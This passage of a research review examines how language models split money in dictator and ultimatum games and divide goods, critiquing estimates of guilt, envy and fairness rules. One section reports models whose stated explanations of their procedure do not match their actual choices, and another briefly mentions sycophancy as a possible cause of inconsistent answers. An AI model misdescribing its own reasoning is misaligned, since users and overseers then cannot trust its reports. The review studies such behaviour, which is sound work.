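The result for guilt depends on a formula that doesn't suit the game. Ross and colleagues set β equal to 1 minus the average share offered, so a proposer who offers nothing has the maximum guilt, β = 1, and one who gives away the whole pot has none. They credit the formula to Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, whose dictators chose between keeping £20 and both players receiving £x. In that game, a dictator who is indifferent between the two options does have β = 1 − x/20, because accepting a smaller x means giving up more for equality.

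GPT-4 offered 46% on average, which the formula converts to a β of 0.54. Human proposers offer slightly more than 40%, according to meta-analyses cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). The same formula would give people a β of almost 0.6, which means more guilt than GPT-4. The models appeared to have more guilt than people because Ross and colleagues compared them with human values that Fehr and Schmidt had obtained by a different method. The conclusion may still be right, since a model that offers nearly half for reasons other than the risk of rejection must have a β of about 0.5 or more, but this calculation doesn't establish it.

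*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) repeated the ultimatum game with Google's Gemma-7B and obtained an α of about 0.454 and a β of about 0.542. It compared these with typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β. The same formula gives this β for an average offer of 45.8%, so the estimate has the same problem.

The estimate of Gemma's envy parameter, α, is probably too high. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, and a responder who accepts $1 out of $10 has an α of at most 0.125. But offers were in whole dollars, and the pots ranged from $2 to $10. The smallest positive offer from a $3 pot is a third of the money, and the indifference formula assigns an α of 1 to a responder who accepts it. Averaged over pots from $3 to $10, a responder with no envy would score 0.34. Most of Gemma's measured envy could therefore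 come from the size of the pots.

### Even splits in ten open-weight models

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, used a better method on ten newer models, all with public weights and between 7 billion and about 400 billion parameters. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers a share p of the pot to player B. If B accepts, B gets p and A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. As a check, the models also played a "pie game", in which B chooses between the two shares, so even a selfish A should split the pot evenly. All the models with reported results for that game split it roughly evenly.

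The prompts varied the size of the pot, whether the model had to explain itself, and its role. The model either played A, in a game described in the first or third person, or advised someone else playing A. The table shows the average offers implied by Cook and colleagues' regressions for prompts that asked for no explanation, along with their estimates of guilt and envy. They published the estimates as logarithms and used α for guilt and β for envy, so the table converts the logarithms back and names the parameters in words.

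| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer as player, first person | Offer as player, third person | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
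| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Eight of the ten models offered between 44% and 54% in at least one role. Human dictators give about 28% on average. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so its parameters could not be estimated for lack of variation. Cook and colleagues conclude that every model whose parameters they could estimate, except Maverick, was more averse to inequality than people typically are. The human averages they cite, from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, convert to about 0.42 and 0.49.

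To get these estimates, Cook and colleagues considered offers in steps of a tenth of the pot and added random error to the Fehr–Schmidt utility of each. The probability of an offer rises with its utility divided by a noise parameter λ. They used maximum likelihood to find the values of guilt, envy and λ that make the observed offers most probable.

The offers alone can't determine all three values. If guilt exceeds 0.5, the even split has the highest utility. Offering less lowers utility by (2 × guilt − 1) for each unit of distance from one half, and offering more lowers it by (1 + 2 × envy). Because the model divides both slopes by λ, the data fix only two ratios:

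(2 × guilt − 1) / λ and (1 + 2 × envy) / λ.

For Phi 4, the fitted values are 1.48 for guilt, 1.82 for envy and 0.31 for λ. Values of 0.99, 0.66 and 0.16 give each offer the same probability as the fitted values do, and so do 0.71, 0 and 0.07. The sizes of the values in the table must therefore depend partly on something other than the offers, perhaps the fitting routine's starting point.

The finding about guilt holds despite this problem, because no combination with a guilt of 0.5 or less can reproduce offers that cluster around one half, and both human averages are below 0.5. The problem does undermine the finding about envy, since Phi 4's offers fit equally well with no envy at all. The guilt values above 1 shouldn't be taken literally, because the dictator game never gives a model the chance to destroy its own money.

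Differences between roles are another reason to treat these estimates with caution. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% when it played A in the third person but recommended offering 1% when it advised A. The first choice implies a guilt parameter of about 0.5 or more and the second implies a lower one, so no single value fits both. The advice may reflect an adviser's role of serving the client more than the model's view of inequality. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that many dictator-game studies ignore the system prompt and the effect of small changes in wording.

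Some even splits may also come from the models' training data about the game. Phi 4's stated reason for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That would be a reason to offer 40% in the ultimatum game, but in this game player A would have kept the whole pot if the offer had been refused.

### Masking the game and steering the model

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' behavior through what they call prompt masking, which keeps the payoffs but changes the story. In one story, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of p, and receives the full market price if the buyer declines. Offers generally moved toward zero as the story became more anonymous and less like sharing. Both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero in the currency versions. Cook and colleagues report changes in offers rather than new values of guilt and envy, but an offer of zero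 implies a guilt below 0.5.

Masking may not uncover a model's real preferences. Few people would call a trader unfair for refusing to give an institution a discount it hadn't asked for. The masked prompt removes the suggestion that two people are sharing something, so a model with a preference for fair sharing could sensibly keep the money.

Personas had less effect. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional identities, with details such as age, occupation and home town. The assigned persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any of the other six models.

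A third method changed the models' internal activity directly. Cook and colleagues recorded the activations for pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent". They averaged the differences to get a control vector, which they added to the activations while the model played. Steering toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and steering in the opposite direction moved them toward one half. At extreme strengths, even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers.

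Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, located the effect more precisely within Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 46.4% of the pot under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was generous and 22.1% when told it was selfish. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into more interpretable features, to find features that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. From these, they selected a group that was relatively more active in tasks requiring explicit reasoning. Giving the model the generous prompt but setting these features to their values from the selfish prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size.

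A steering vector built from the dictator game also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, where an investor gives money to another player hoping for a return, steering in one direction raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and steering in the other cut it to 2.8%. The vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model write larger or smaller numbers. These results show that something inside the model controls how much it gives, but the vector could reflect a concern for equality, for the other player or for appearing generous.

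### Offers above one half

Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the ultimatum game for pots from $10 to $10,000, against a human or another AI. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share each model would accept as responder, or advise a person to accept. The table's last column applies the indifference formula to the average of those shares, so it is only a rough guide.

| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share | Implied α |
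|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.32 |

Four of the six models have low values of α, which agrees with Ross and colleagues' finding that models tend to accept poor offers. But two models offered well over half, which the Fehr–Schmidt formula can't explain. Offering $7 out of $10 leaves the proposer with $3, which is $4 less than the other player gets, for a utility of 3 − 4α. That exceeds the utility of 5 from an even split only if α is below −0.5, meaning the proposer enjoys having less than the other player. Cook and colleagues' method allows only positive values of α, so it has to treat such offers as random error.

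Fear of rejection doesn't justify these offers either, since a responder who dislikes inequality will accept half. Yet it was the most common reason the models gave. In one example, Mistral advised keeping $1 and giving another AI $9 to make some payment more likely. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training models to be helpful may have made them too generous. Their data don't test that explanation, and misjudging the risk of rejection would produce the same offers.

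Role also had large effects that the averages don't show. With $10 at stake and an AI as responder, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the pot when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a person. Four of the six models offered a smaller share when the pot was larger. Llama 3.2 3B's offer fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pot, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no change when all the payoffs are multiplied by ten. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful effect of pot size.

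### Token probabilities and the axioms of choice

All these estimates assume that a model's choices reflect preferences stable enough to measure. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this assumption using the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. When a model must reply "A" or "B", it computes a score for each token (a unit of text) and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion has the same form as the logit model that economists use to describe noisy choices. If the scores behave like utilities, researchers can use them to measure the strength of a preference directly instead of inferring it from repeated choices.

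Their task involved choosing between investments with different returns and risks, not sharing money, so it gives no estimate of envy or guilt. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on six requirements. For the closed models, they generally had to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers.

| Requirement | Test | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the model choose one of the listed options? | 0.758–1.000 |
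| Monotonicity | Does it favor an investment with a higher return and lower risk? | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Does its preference pass through indifference as one investment gradually improves? | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If it favors A over B and B over C, does it favor A over C? | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Does it give identical investments equal probability? | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Do the odds between two investments stay the same when a worse third one appears? | 0.122–0.920 |

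The models therefore ranked investments sensibly, but irrelevant details easily changed their choices when options were close. When offered two identical investments, some models put almost all the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster removed this position bias from most of the other tests by also presenting each pair in reverse order and averaging the results. Gemma 4 had the lowest score for independence, 0.122, which corresponds to a worse third option changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

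That failure matters for estimates of guilt because Cook and colleagues' method also uses a logit model, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives. If AI models also violate this assumption in sharing games, the estimates could change with the list of permitted offers, even if the AI model's ranking of those offers stayed the same.

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide points between themselves and another player 25 times, at different exchange rates. They scored how closely each set of choices fit the maximization of a single utility function, with 1 as a perfect score. The models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, while averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. These scores support the view that the models have stable preferences within the task, but they don't show what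 those preferences are, because a perfectly selfish player would also score 1. Replacing open-ended answers with multiple choice significantly changed the models' decisions in about half of the other games they played.

### Why games suggest equality and division tasks suggest efficiency

In a standard dictator game, a dollar is worth the same whoever receives it, so every split of $10 has the same total. The sum rule therefore ranks all splits equally, while maximin, Nash welfare and inequity aversion all rank an even split highest. A model that puts the total first and uses equality only to break ties would split every pot evenly and appear strongly averse to inequality. In the three-good problem, by contrast, choosing (45, 65) instead of (80, 40) lowers the total by 10 points, and choosing exact equality at (35, 35) lowers it by 50.

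In the identical-goods test in Cookson and colleagues' earlier draft, Claude, Gemini and GPT all split the goods equally when doing so didn't reduce the total, just as most models split the pot in dictator games. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped as soon as an equal split reduced the total, while GPT did so only when the reduction was larger.

An even split is also easy to find because a model can halve a sum of money without comparing utilities. The shortcuts that may explain the high totals in division problems therefore have no counterpart in these games.

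The model's stake also matters, because a dictator who gives away half gives up some of its own payoff for equality while the group's total stays the same. Someone without a stake would face no conflict between equality and efficiency in this game. The low envy that Ross and colleagues found fits the division results rather well, since accepting $2 out of $10 instead of rejecting it raises both the total and the lowest payoff.

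The two kinds of experiment mostly tested different models, which could explain some of the difference. But a single model could produce both patterns without changing its rule.

### Payoff tables that can separate the rules

The payoffs determine whether a choice can distinguish between the rules. In the table below, a planner pays two other people, and each column shows which option a rule selects.

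| Options | Sum rule | Maximin | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) or (5, 5) | Tie | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (9, 3) or (5, 5) | (9, 3) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| (9, 5) or (5, 5) | (9, 5) | Tie | (5, 5) |
| (10, 5) or (4, 4) | (10, 5) | (10, 5) | (4, 4) |
| (14, 3), (9, 5) or (4, 4) | (14, 3) | (9, 5) | (4, 4) |

The first row is the dictator's problem without the self-interest, and it distinguishes the rules only because one of them rates the options equally. The second row separates the sum rule from the other two. The third and fourth isolate a dislike of gaps, because the more equal option helps nobody. Only the last row separates all three rules. In that row, a Fehr–Schmidt planner, who maximizes the total minus k times the gap, chooses (14, 3) if k is below 0.43, (9, 5) if k is between 0.43 and 1.5, and (4, 4) if k is above 1.5. Choosing (9, 5) is therefore consistent with both maximin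 and moderate inequity aversion.

An ultimatum responder chooses between payoffs such as (8, 2) and (0, 0). The sum rule and maximin both favor accepting, so a rejection is evidence that the responder follows neither. But the responder may reject to punish the proposer, and accepting fits self-interest as well as it fits either rule.

Dictator games become more informative if the experimenter multiplies whatever the dictator gives. With a multiplier of 4 and a pot of $10, a dictator following the sum rule gives everything away, for payoffs of (0, 40), while one following maximin or equality gives $2, for (8, 8). With a multiplier of 0.25, a dictator following the sum rule keeps everything, while one following either of the other rules gives $8, for (2, 2). No multiplier above zero distinguishes maximin from equality, because the lowest payoff is always highest when the two payoffs are equal.

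Varying the multiplier also gives tighter bounds on guilt. With a multiplier of m, each dollar given reduces the dictator's lead over the recipient by 1 + m dollars, so a Fehr–Schmidt dictator gives only if the guilt parameter β exceeds 1/(1 + m). The threshold is 0.2 for a multiplier of 4, 0.5 for the ordinary game and 0.8 for a multiplier of 0.25. At a multiplier of zero, giving destroys the money and the threshold is 1, so this version would directly test the guilt values above 1 that Cook and colleagues estimated. Zhang and colleagues used multipliers of 4 and 0.25, and their steering vector raised giving at both. Since giving at 0.25 shrinks the total, the vector evidently doesn't just make the model favor larger totals.

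Even with multipliers, two-person games can't show whether a dictator who is ahead feels guilty about the gap or wants to help the person who has less, because both motives have the same formula in that position (Charness and Rabin's ρ equals β). *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of human choices, suggests that guilt may be better understood as a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further. The dictator has to be behind for the choice to distinguish the motives, as in Charness and Rabin's choice between (750, 400) and (400, 400), where envy favors (400, 400) and concern for others favors (750, 400).

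Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, combined fifteen tests of this general kind, some of them about the environment. For three models, including Gemma 4 31B, they estimated separate weights for factors including the model's own payoff, the other player's payoff and the gap between the two. They then compared these estimates with the models' choices in three social dilemmas, such as contributing to a public good or conserving a shared resource. The estimates did not consistently predict those choices. Estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others, so the models' behavior had some regularity that the standard tests missed.

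## Tests of whether a model keeps to one rule

A model that applies one rule should give consistent answers when the question changes but the stakes don't. Suppose a planner returns (80, 40) for the three-good problem and later returns (45, 65). If the two prompts were identical, the change is noise. If the second prompt only listed the goods in a different order, the change is a framing effect, a response to something irrelevant to who should get what. But if the second prompt added that a flood had destroyed person 2's home, the model may be following a context-dependent principle, such as maximizing the total unless someone is in need. Only noise and framing effects are evidence against the claim that the model has a rule.

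### Searching for an exponent

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, searched for the power-mean exponent that best describes a model's choices, using scenarios such as disaster relief. Their outcomes are harms to groups of people, so the planner wants the power mean to be as low as possible:

M(s; p) = (w₁s₁ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

Here s is the harm to each group and w is the group's weight, which the experimenter sets. At p = 1 the formula adds up the weighted harms, which is the sum rule. Larger values of p put more emphasis on the worst harm, and at infinity only the worst harm counts, which is maximin.

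Each answer gives an upper or lower bound on the exponent p. Suppose two groups have equal weights and the model must choose between harms of (7, 1) and (5, 5). The total is lower under (7, 1), and the worst harm is lower under (5, 5). Because 7² + 1² = 5² + 5², the options are equally bad at exactly p = 2, so a model that picks (5, 5) has an exponent above 2. The next question could be a choice between (12, 1) and (10, 9), which are equally bad at p = 3. Further questions continue this binary search, each cutting the remaining range roughly in half.

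To halve the range of p, which extends to infinity, Becquey and colleagues measure the distance between two exponents by the largest difference that switching between them can make to an outcome's score. This also places exponents close together when they give almost the same rule. For two equally weighted groups with harms between 0 and 1, the distance is 0.21 between exponents of 1 and 2, but only 0.007 between 50 and 100. Locating a model's rule to within 0.0001 took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25.

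The test consisted of 100 searches from each end of the exponent range, 1 and infinity, on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. If a model has a fixed exponent, searches from both ends should arrive at it. In the disaster scenario, searches that started at 1 ended near the sum rule for all four models, while searches that started at infinity tended to end at more egalitarian exponents.

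Becquey and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain this. The opening dilemmas would hint at a position, and the model would stick to it to please the user. They propose mixing in random dilemmas to remove the hint. But a choice between (7, 1) and (5, 5) gives little hint of what the user wants to hear. The experiment also didn't vary the user's apparent opinion, so it can't distinguish sycophancy from other causes.

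One alternative is that the model is indifferent. When two options are almost equally bad, it may pick one arbitrarily, for instance because it comes first. All four models ran at temperature 0, a setting that selects the most probable output at each step, so a 51 to 49 preference would look the same as a 99 to 1 preference. A single arbitrary answer early in an ordinary binary search can also permanently eliminate the half of the range that contains the best exponent.

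The model may also follow a rule that no single exponent describes, such as maximizing total welfare until someone becomes desperate. Searches that start from opposite ends of the range of exponents present different dilemmas, so they could assign this model two different exponents even though it followed the same rule throughout.

Asking a fixed set of dilemmas in random order, each in a new conversation, would help to separate these explanations. If the effect of the starting point disappeared, the earlier questions had probably caused it. If a model's choices still contradicted its estimated exponent when one option was much worse than the other, indifference could not explain the contradiction.

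### Producing a division and picking one from a list

A model may fail to choose an equal division because it never finds one. To test this, Hosseini and Khanna gave their four 2024 models a menu of four or five finished divisions for each of five problems and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o picked the exactly equal division in more than 60% of runs on every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in more than 70% of runs on four of the five. On problem I6, where GPT-4o had produced (45, 45, 45) once in 100 runs and Claude never had, both picked it from the menu more than 80% of the time. Even with the menu, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B picked equal divisions in less than 2% of runs overall.

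In the three-good problem, one of the five, GPT-4o and Claude usually chose (35, 35) from a list that also contained (45, 65), which is better for both people. A planner who maximizes the total minus k times the gap between the two people would choose (35, 35) from that list only if k were above 3.

The contrast probably arises partly because equal divisions are hard to find. Even when prompted to aim for exact equality, GPT-4o found (35, 35) in only 16% of runs. A menu also changes the task from matching goods with people to comparing finished results, which may make equality more noticeable and attractive. To separate the two explanations, a tester could show a model its own division next to the equal one and ask which is fairer.

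Another menu, for a three-person problem, offered no equal division. Its options ranged from (45, 45, 25), with a gap of 20, to (92, 45, 20), with a gap of 72. GPT-4o chose the smallest gap in 89% of runs and Claude in 73%, while Gemini chose the largest gap in 93% and Llama in 73%. The menu also included (48, 45, 25), which gives person 1 a good that the smallest-gap division discards. Choosing the smallest gap over this option helps nobody, so GPT-4o and Claude appear to have been minimizing the gap rather than helping the worst-off. However, the paper prints the first option as (45, 45, 45), although the goods and the gap it lists match (45, 45, 25). If the prompts contained the same misprint, these two models were choosing what looked like perfect equality.

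The models' answers also changed when Hosseini and Khanna added explanations to the menu of which fairness criteria each option met. Llama's most common choice switched to an exactly equal division in four of the five problems, and Gemini's and Claude's switched to a maximin division in three. Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models were reacting to words such as "equitable" and "maximin".

The order of the goods could matter even more. With a fixed answer format, Gemini gave the same division in 99 of 100 runs on a six-good problem. After Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the goods, it gave that division in only 7. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed that Gemini's answer depended on the order.

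### Giving the planner a share

Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients. The table shows each model's most common answer when it was the planner in I6, and when it was person 2 or person 3 in other versions of the problem. Some values differ by a point or two between versions.

| Model | As planner | As person 2 | As person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | (48, 60, 52), 43% | (48, 20, 97), 35% | (49, 60, 54), 32% |
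| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | (48, 60, 52), 57% | (49, 40, 54), 88% | (49, 40, 54), 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | (48, 40, 52), 29% | (49, 40, 54), 100% | (48, 20, 97), 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | (48, 20, 97), 69% | (48, 20, 97), 98% | (49, 20, 97), 98% |

Self-interest explains Gemini's answer as person 3, which raised its own utility from 52 to 97. But it can't explain GPT-4o's most common answer as person 2, which gave it a utility of only 20. GPT-4o's most common answer as planner gave person 2 a utility of 60. Human participants' answers did not differ significantly between the roles.

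As person 2, Claude discarded a good worth 20 points that it would have given to person 2 as planner, perhaps on the reasonable principle of not favoring itself. But that principle doesn't explain why Claude discarded the same good in every run as person 3, when person 2 lost the 20 points and Claude gained nothing.

### Judging one's own share

Han and colleagues kept the model in the participant's role and varied the information it had and the question it was asked. They reused questions about dividing ten goods among four pirates, which 150 people had already answered in sequences of ten. Each model answered the same sequences, about 1,500 questions in total, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. The last column of the table shows which criterion dominated the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 when the division was not envy-free.

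| Treatment | Sees everyone's share | Knows others' valuations | Question | Main criterion in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Is your share acceptable? | Proportionality (75–100%) |
| 2 | Yes | No | Is your share acceptable? | Proportionality (28–47%) |
| 3 | Yes | No | Keep or swap? | Own payoff (65–97%) |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Is your share acceptable? | Envy-freeness (56–95%) |
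| 5 | Yes | Yes | Keep or swap? | Own payoff (65–97%) |

When the division was envy-free, the models mostly cited envy-freeness regardless of the question. The answer labels are approximate, since a second labeling model agreed with the first on 77.5% of answers.

Han and colleagues conclude that the question determines the fairness criterion, but the information in the prompt also matters. In treatment 1, the pirate can't see the other shares and so can't check for envy, which makes proportionality a sensible substitute.

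The change between treatments 2 and 4 is harder to justify. The model moved from proportionality to envy-freeness when it was also told the other pirates' valuations, but envy depends only on its own valuations, which it already knew in treatment 2. It may simply have used whichever rule was easier to check. The sample prompt for treatment 2 states what the whole treasure is worth to the model, so checking proportionality only requires dividing by four. The sample prompt for treatment 4 omits that total, which makes comparing shares easier.

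The next table shows how often people and four of the models accepted a share or declined to swap it. A maximin share is the most a person could guarantee themselves by sorting the goods into four piles and receiving the worst pile.

| Criterion the division meets | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | 81% | 97% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
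| Proportionality | 66% | 64% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 19% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| EF1 | 39% | 22% | 34% | 5% | 4% |

GPT-5.6 Terra comes close to applying a single strict rule. The swap questions exaggerate this, because a selfish pirate would also keep a share exactly when no other share was worth more. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was just as strict in treatment 4, which asked only whether its share was acceptable. Gemini accepted about 91% of envy-free shares and none that met only EF1 or the maximin-share criterion.

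DeepSeek-R1 behaved as if it followed a different principle. When it had only its own valuations, it kept a proportional share instead of swapping in about 27% of cases. When it also had the others' valuations, that figure rose to about 95%. It made only 35% of the available swaps that would benefit itself alone, compared with 72% for people and over 99% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but it made 85% of those that would benefit both sides. A tendency to avoid gaining at someone else's expense would explain all of these results, since the model can act on it only when it has the others' valuations.

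Changing the story occasionally had a large effect. When refugees dividing relief supplies replaced the pirates in treatment 1, Phi-4's acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100% to 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance of maximin shares rose from 7% to 43%. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered acceptance across models.

Overall, the models matched individual human answers 55% to 67% of the time. Always giving the most common human answer matched 81% in a held-out part of the data, but that figure is inflated because only about four people answered each question. If four people had chosen yes or no by coin toss, the most common answer would still have matched 69% of their answers on average.

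Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers. Phi-4's agreement on held-out questions rose from 46% to 73%, but it had learned to answer "yes" every time in treatments 2 and 4. Its starting score of 5.7% in treatment 4 was suspiciously low, since always answering "yes" scored 64.2% and always answering "no" should therefore have scored 35.8%. Invalid answers may account for some of the improvement. Gemma 3's agreement fell from 56% to 50% and collapsed on the swap questions. Neither result suggests that the models learned under what conditions people find a share acceptable.

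### Choice tests and repeated games

Abels and colleagues, whose one-off choice tests did not consistently predict how models played three social dilemmas, used the same utility formula for the tests and the games:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − e × gap + g × environmental outcome.

Without a persona, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B all gave their partner about half of their concern for money in the tests (a of about 0.5), so they valued a token equally whoever received it. In all three games, the partner's share was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games, and their dislike of inequality (e) was near zero in both the tests and the games.

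When a is 0.5 and e is zero, the monetary part of the formula is the sum rule. That fits the view that even splits in dictator games can come from breaking ties between equal totals, although the ten models Cook and colleagues tested were different ones.

Noise is unlikely to explain the drop in a. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, ran 100 of them ten times each, and estimated the preferences together with a model of imperfect choice that allowed for random lapses, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous move. They also looked separately at final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan. The AI models still earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted.

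It is less clear whether the drop reflects framing or a principle. Each game had only one description, so its wording could have mattered. The prompt also described the rules the partners followed, such as contributing the same amount every round or copying the model's previous move. A model might reasonably care less about a partner who contributes little, as Charness and Rabin's participants became less generous after bad treatment. The formula has no term for this response, so it would appear as a lower value of a.

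Personas produced the intended broad differences, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.92 between intended and estimated weights. But the same instruction could have different effects in different games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss, but 0.42 in one about harvesting a shared resource.

### Explanations that don't match the choice

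Another way to test consistency is to ask a model which rule it used. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested four small open models this way in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*. Each model received four users' ratings of 25, 50 or 75 items, recommended ten items to the group, and explained its procedure in plain language. The researchers compared the models' lists with those produced by several aggregation rules, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect match.

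The table shows two of the models. Every user rated every item, so averaging the ratings gives the same list as the sum rule. The maximax rule favors items with the highest rating from any one user.

| Model | Items | Match with sum rule | Match with maximax | Explanations that mention averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 25 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 74% |
| Gemma 3 | 50 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 84% |
| Gemma 3 | 75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 79% |
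| Llama 3.1 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 74% |

Gemma's explanations usually described averaging the ratings, but with 25 or 50 items its lists were closer to maximax. The differences are small, and the two rules often favor the same items, so this is weak evidence that Gemma followed maximax. The mismatch is clearer for Llama. As the number of items grew, its explanations mentioned averaging more often, while its lists moved further from those that averaging would produce. With 25 items, 76% of Llama's explanations cited popularity without defining it.

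Some of the models' explanations cited considerations they had little basis for. With 75 items, 64% of Mistral NeMo's explanations mentioned diversity, although the prompt identified the items only by number and gave no information about what they were. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models were combining several criteria, which could explain why their lists matched the sum rule less well. It is equally plausible that the explanations repeat typical claims about recommender systems. A tester could check by changing the ratings so that the stated procedure required a different list, then seeing whether the recommendation changed.

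### Designs that separate the causes

Repeating an identical prompt measures how much a model's answers vary by chance. If a model chooses between two divisions and picks one with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 18% when q is 0.9. Disagreement at that rate between two wordings would therefore not show a framing effect. If one wording gave (80, 40) in 90% of runs and another gave it in 30%, the answers would disagree 66% of the time, compared with 18% for reruns of the first prompt and 42% for reruns of the second.

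Researchers often randomize the order of the options and average the results. *Utility Engineering* (2025) does this and treats inconsistent answers as probabilities. Averaging gives a cleaner estimate of the preference, but it hides the framing effect. A model that always picks the first option gets a 50% preference for each, the same as a model that picks at random. Reporting the results for each order separately would distinguish the two models.

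*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares every pair of items in random order, under four versions of the system prompt, with repeated samples. As its title states, several rankings predict the model's answers better than one. A model would produce that pattern if it switched between principles or if it responded to the prompt's wording. If each ranking went with a particular wording, the wording would be the better explanation.

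Other designs check whether answers agree with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asks models for the same values in two ways. Suppose a model says a user would pay at most $30 for one item and $20 for another, and the items cost $15 and $10. The user gains $15 from the first and $10 from the second, so the model should also say the second must become $5 cheaper to be equally attractive. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares graded versions of one option with a fixed alternative. Using this method on Becquey and colleagues' dilemmas would show whether a model's choices reverse once, near its supposed exponent, or go back and forth.

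A model's choice can also depend on how many options it is given. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) presents actions based on six moral values one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. The same approach would show whether GPT-4o's preference for (35, 35) holds both when the menu contains all 27 divisions of the three goods and when it contains only (35, 35) and (45, 65).

To identify a context-dependent principle, a tester has to state in advance which fact the principle depends on, vary that fact separately from the wording, and then test the principle on new problems. For DeepSeek-R1, the tester would present the other pirates' valuations in several formats and check whether the model refuses harmful swaps in every format and accepts the same swaps when they become harmless.

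Some changes of context are hard to analyze this way. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models were more willing to endorse harming someone for the greater good after discussing a dilemma with other models than when they answered alone. The discussion may have supplied arguments that a model should take into account, or only added social pressure. Showing a single model the same arguments without the other speakers would help distinguish these explanations.

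## What happens when the rule is named, reserved or delegated

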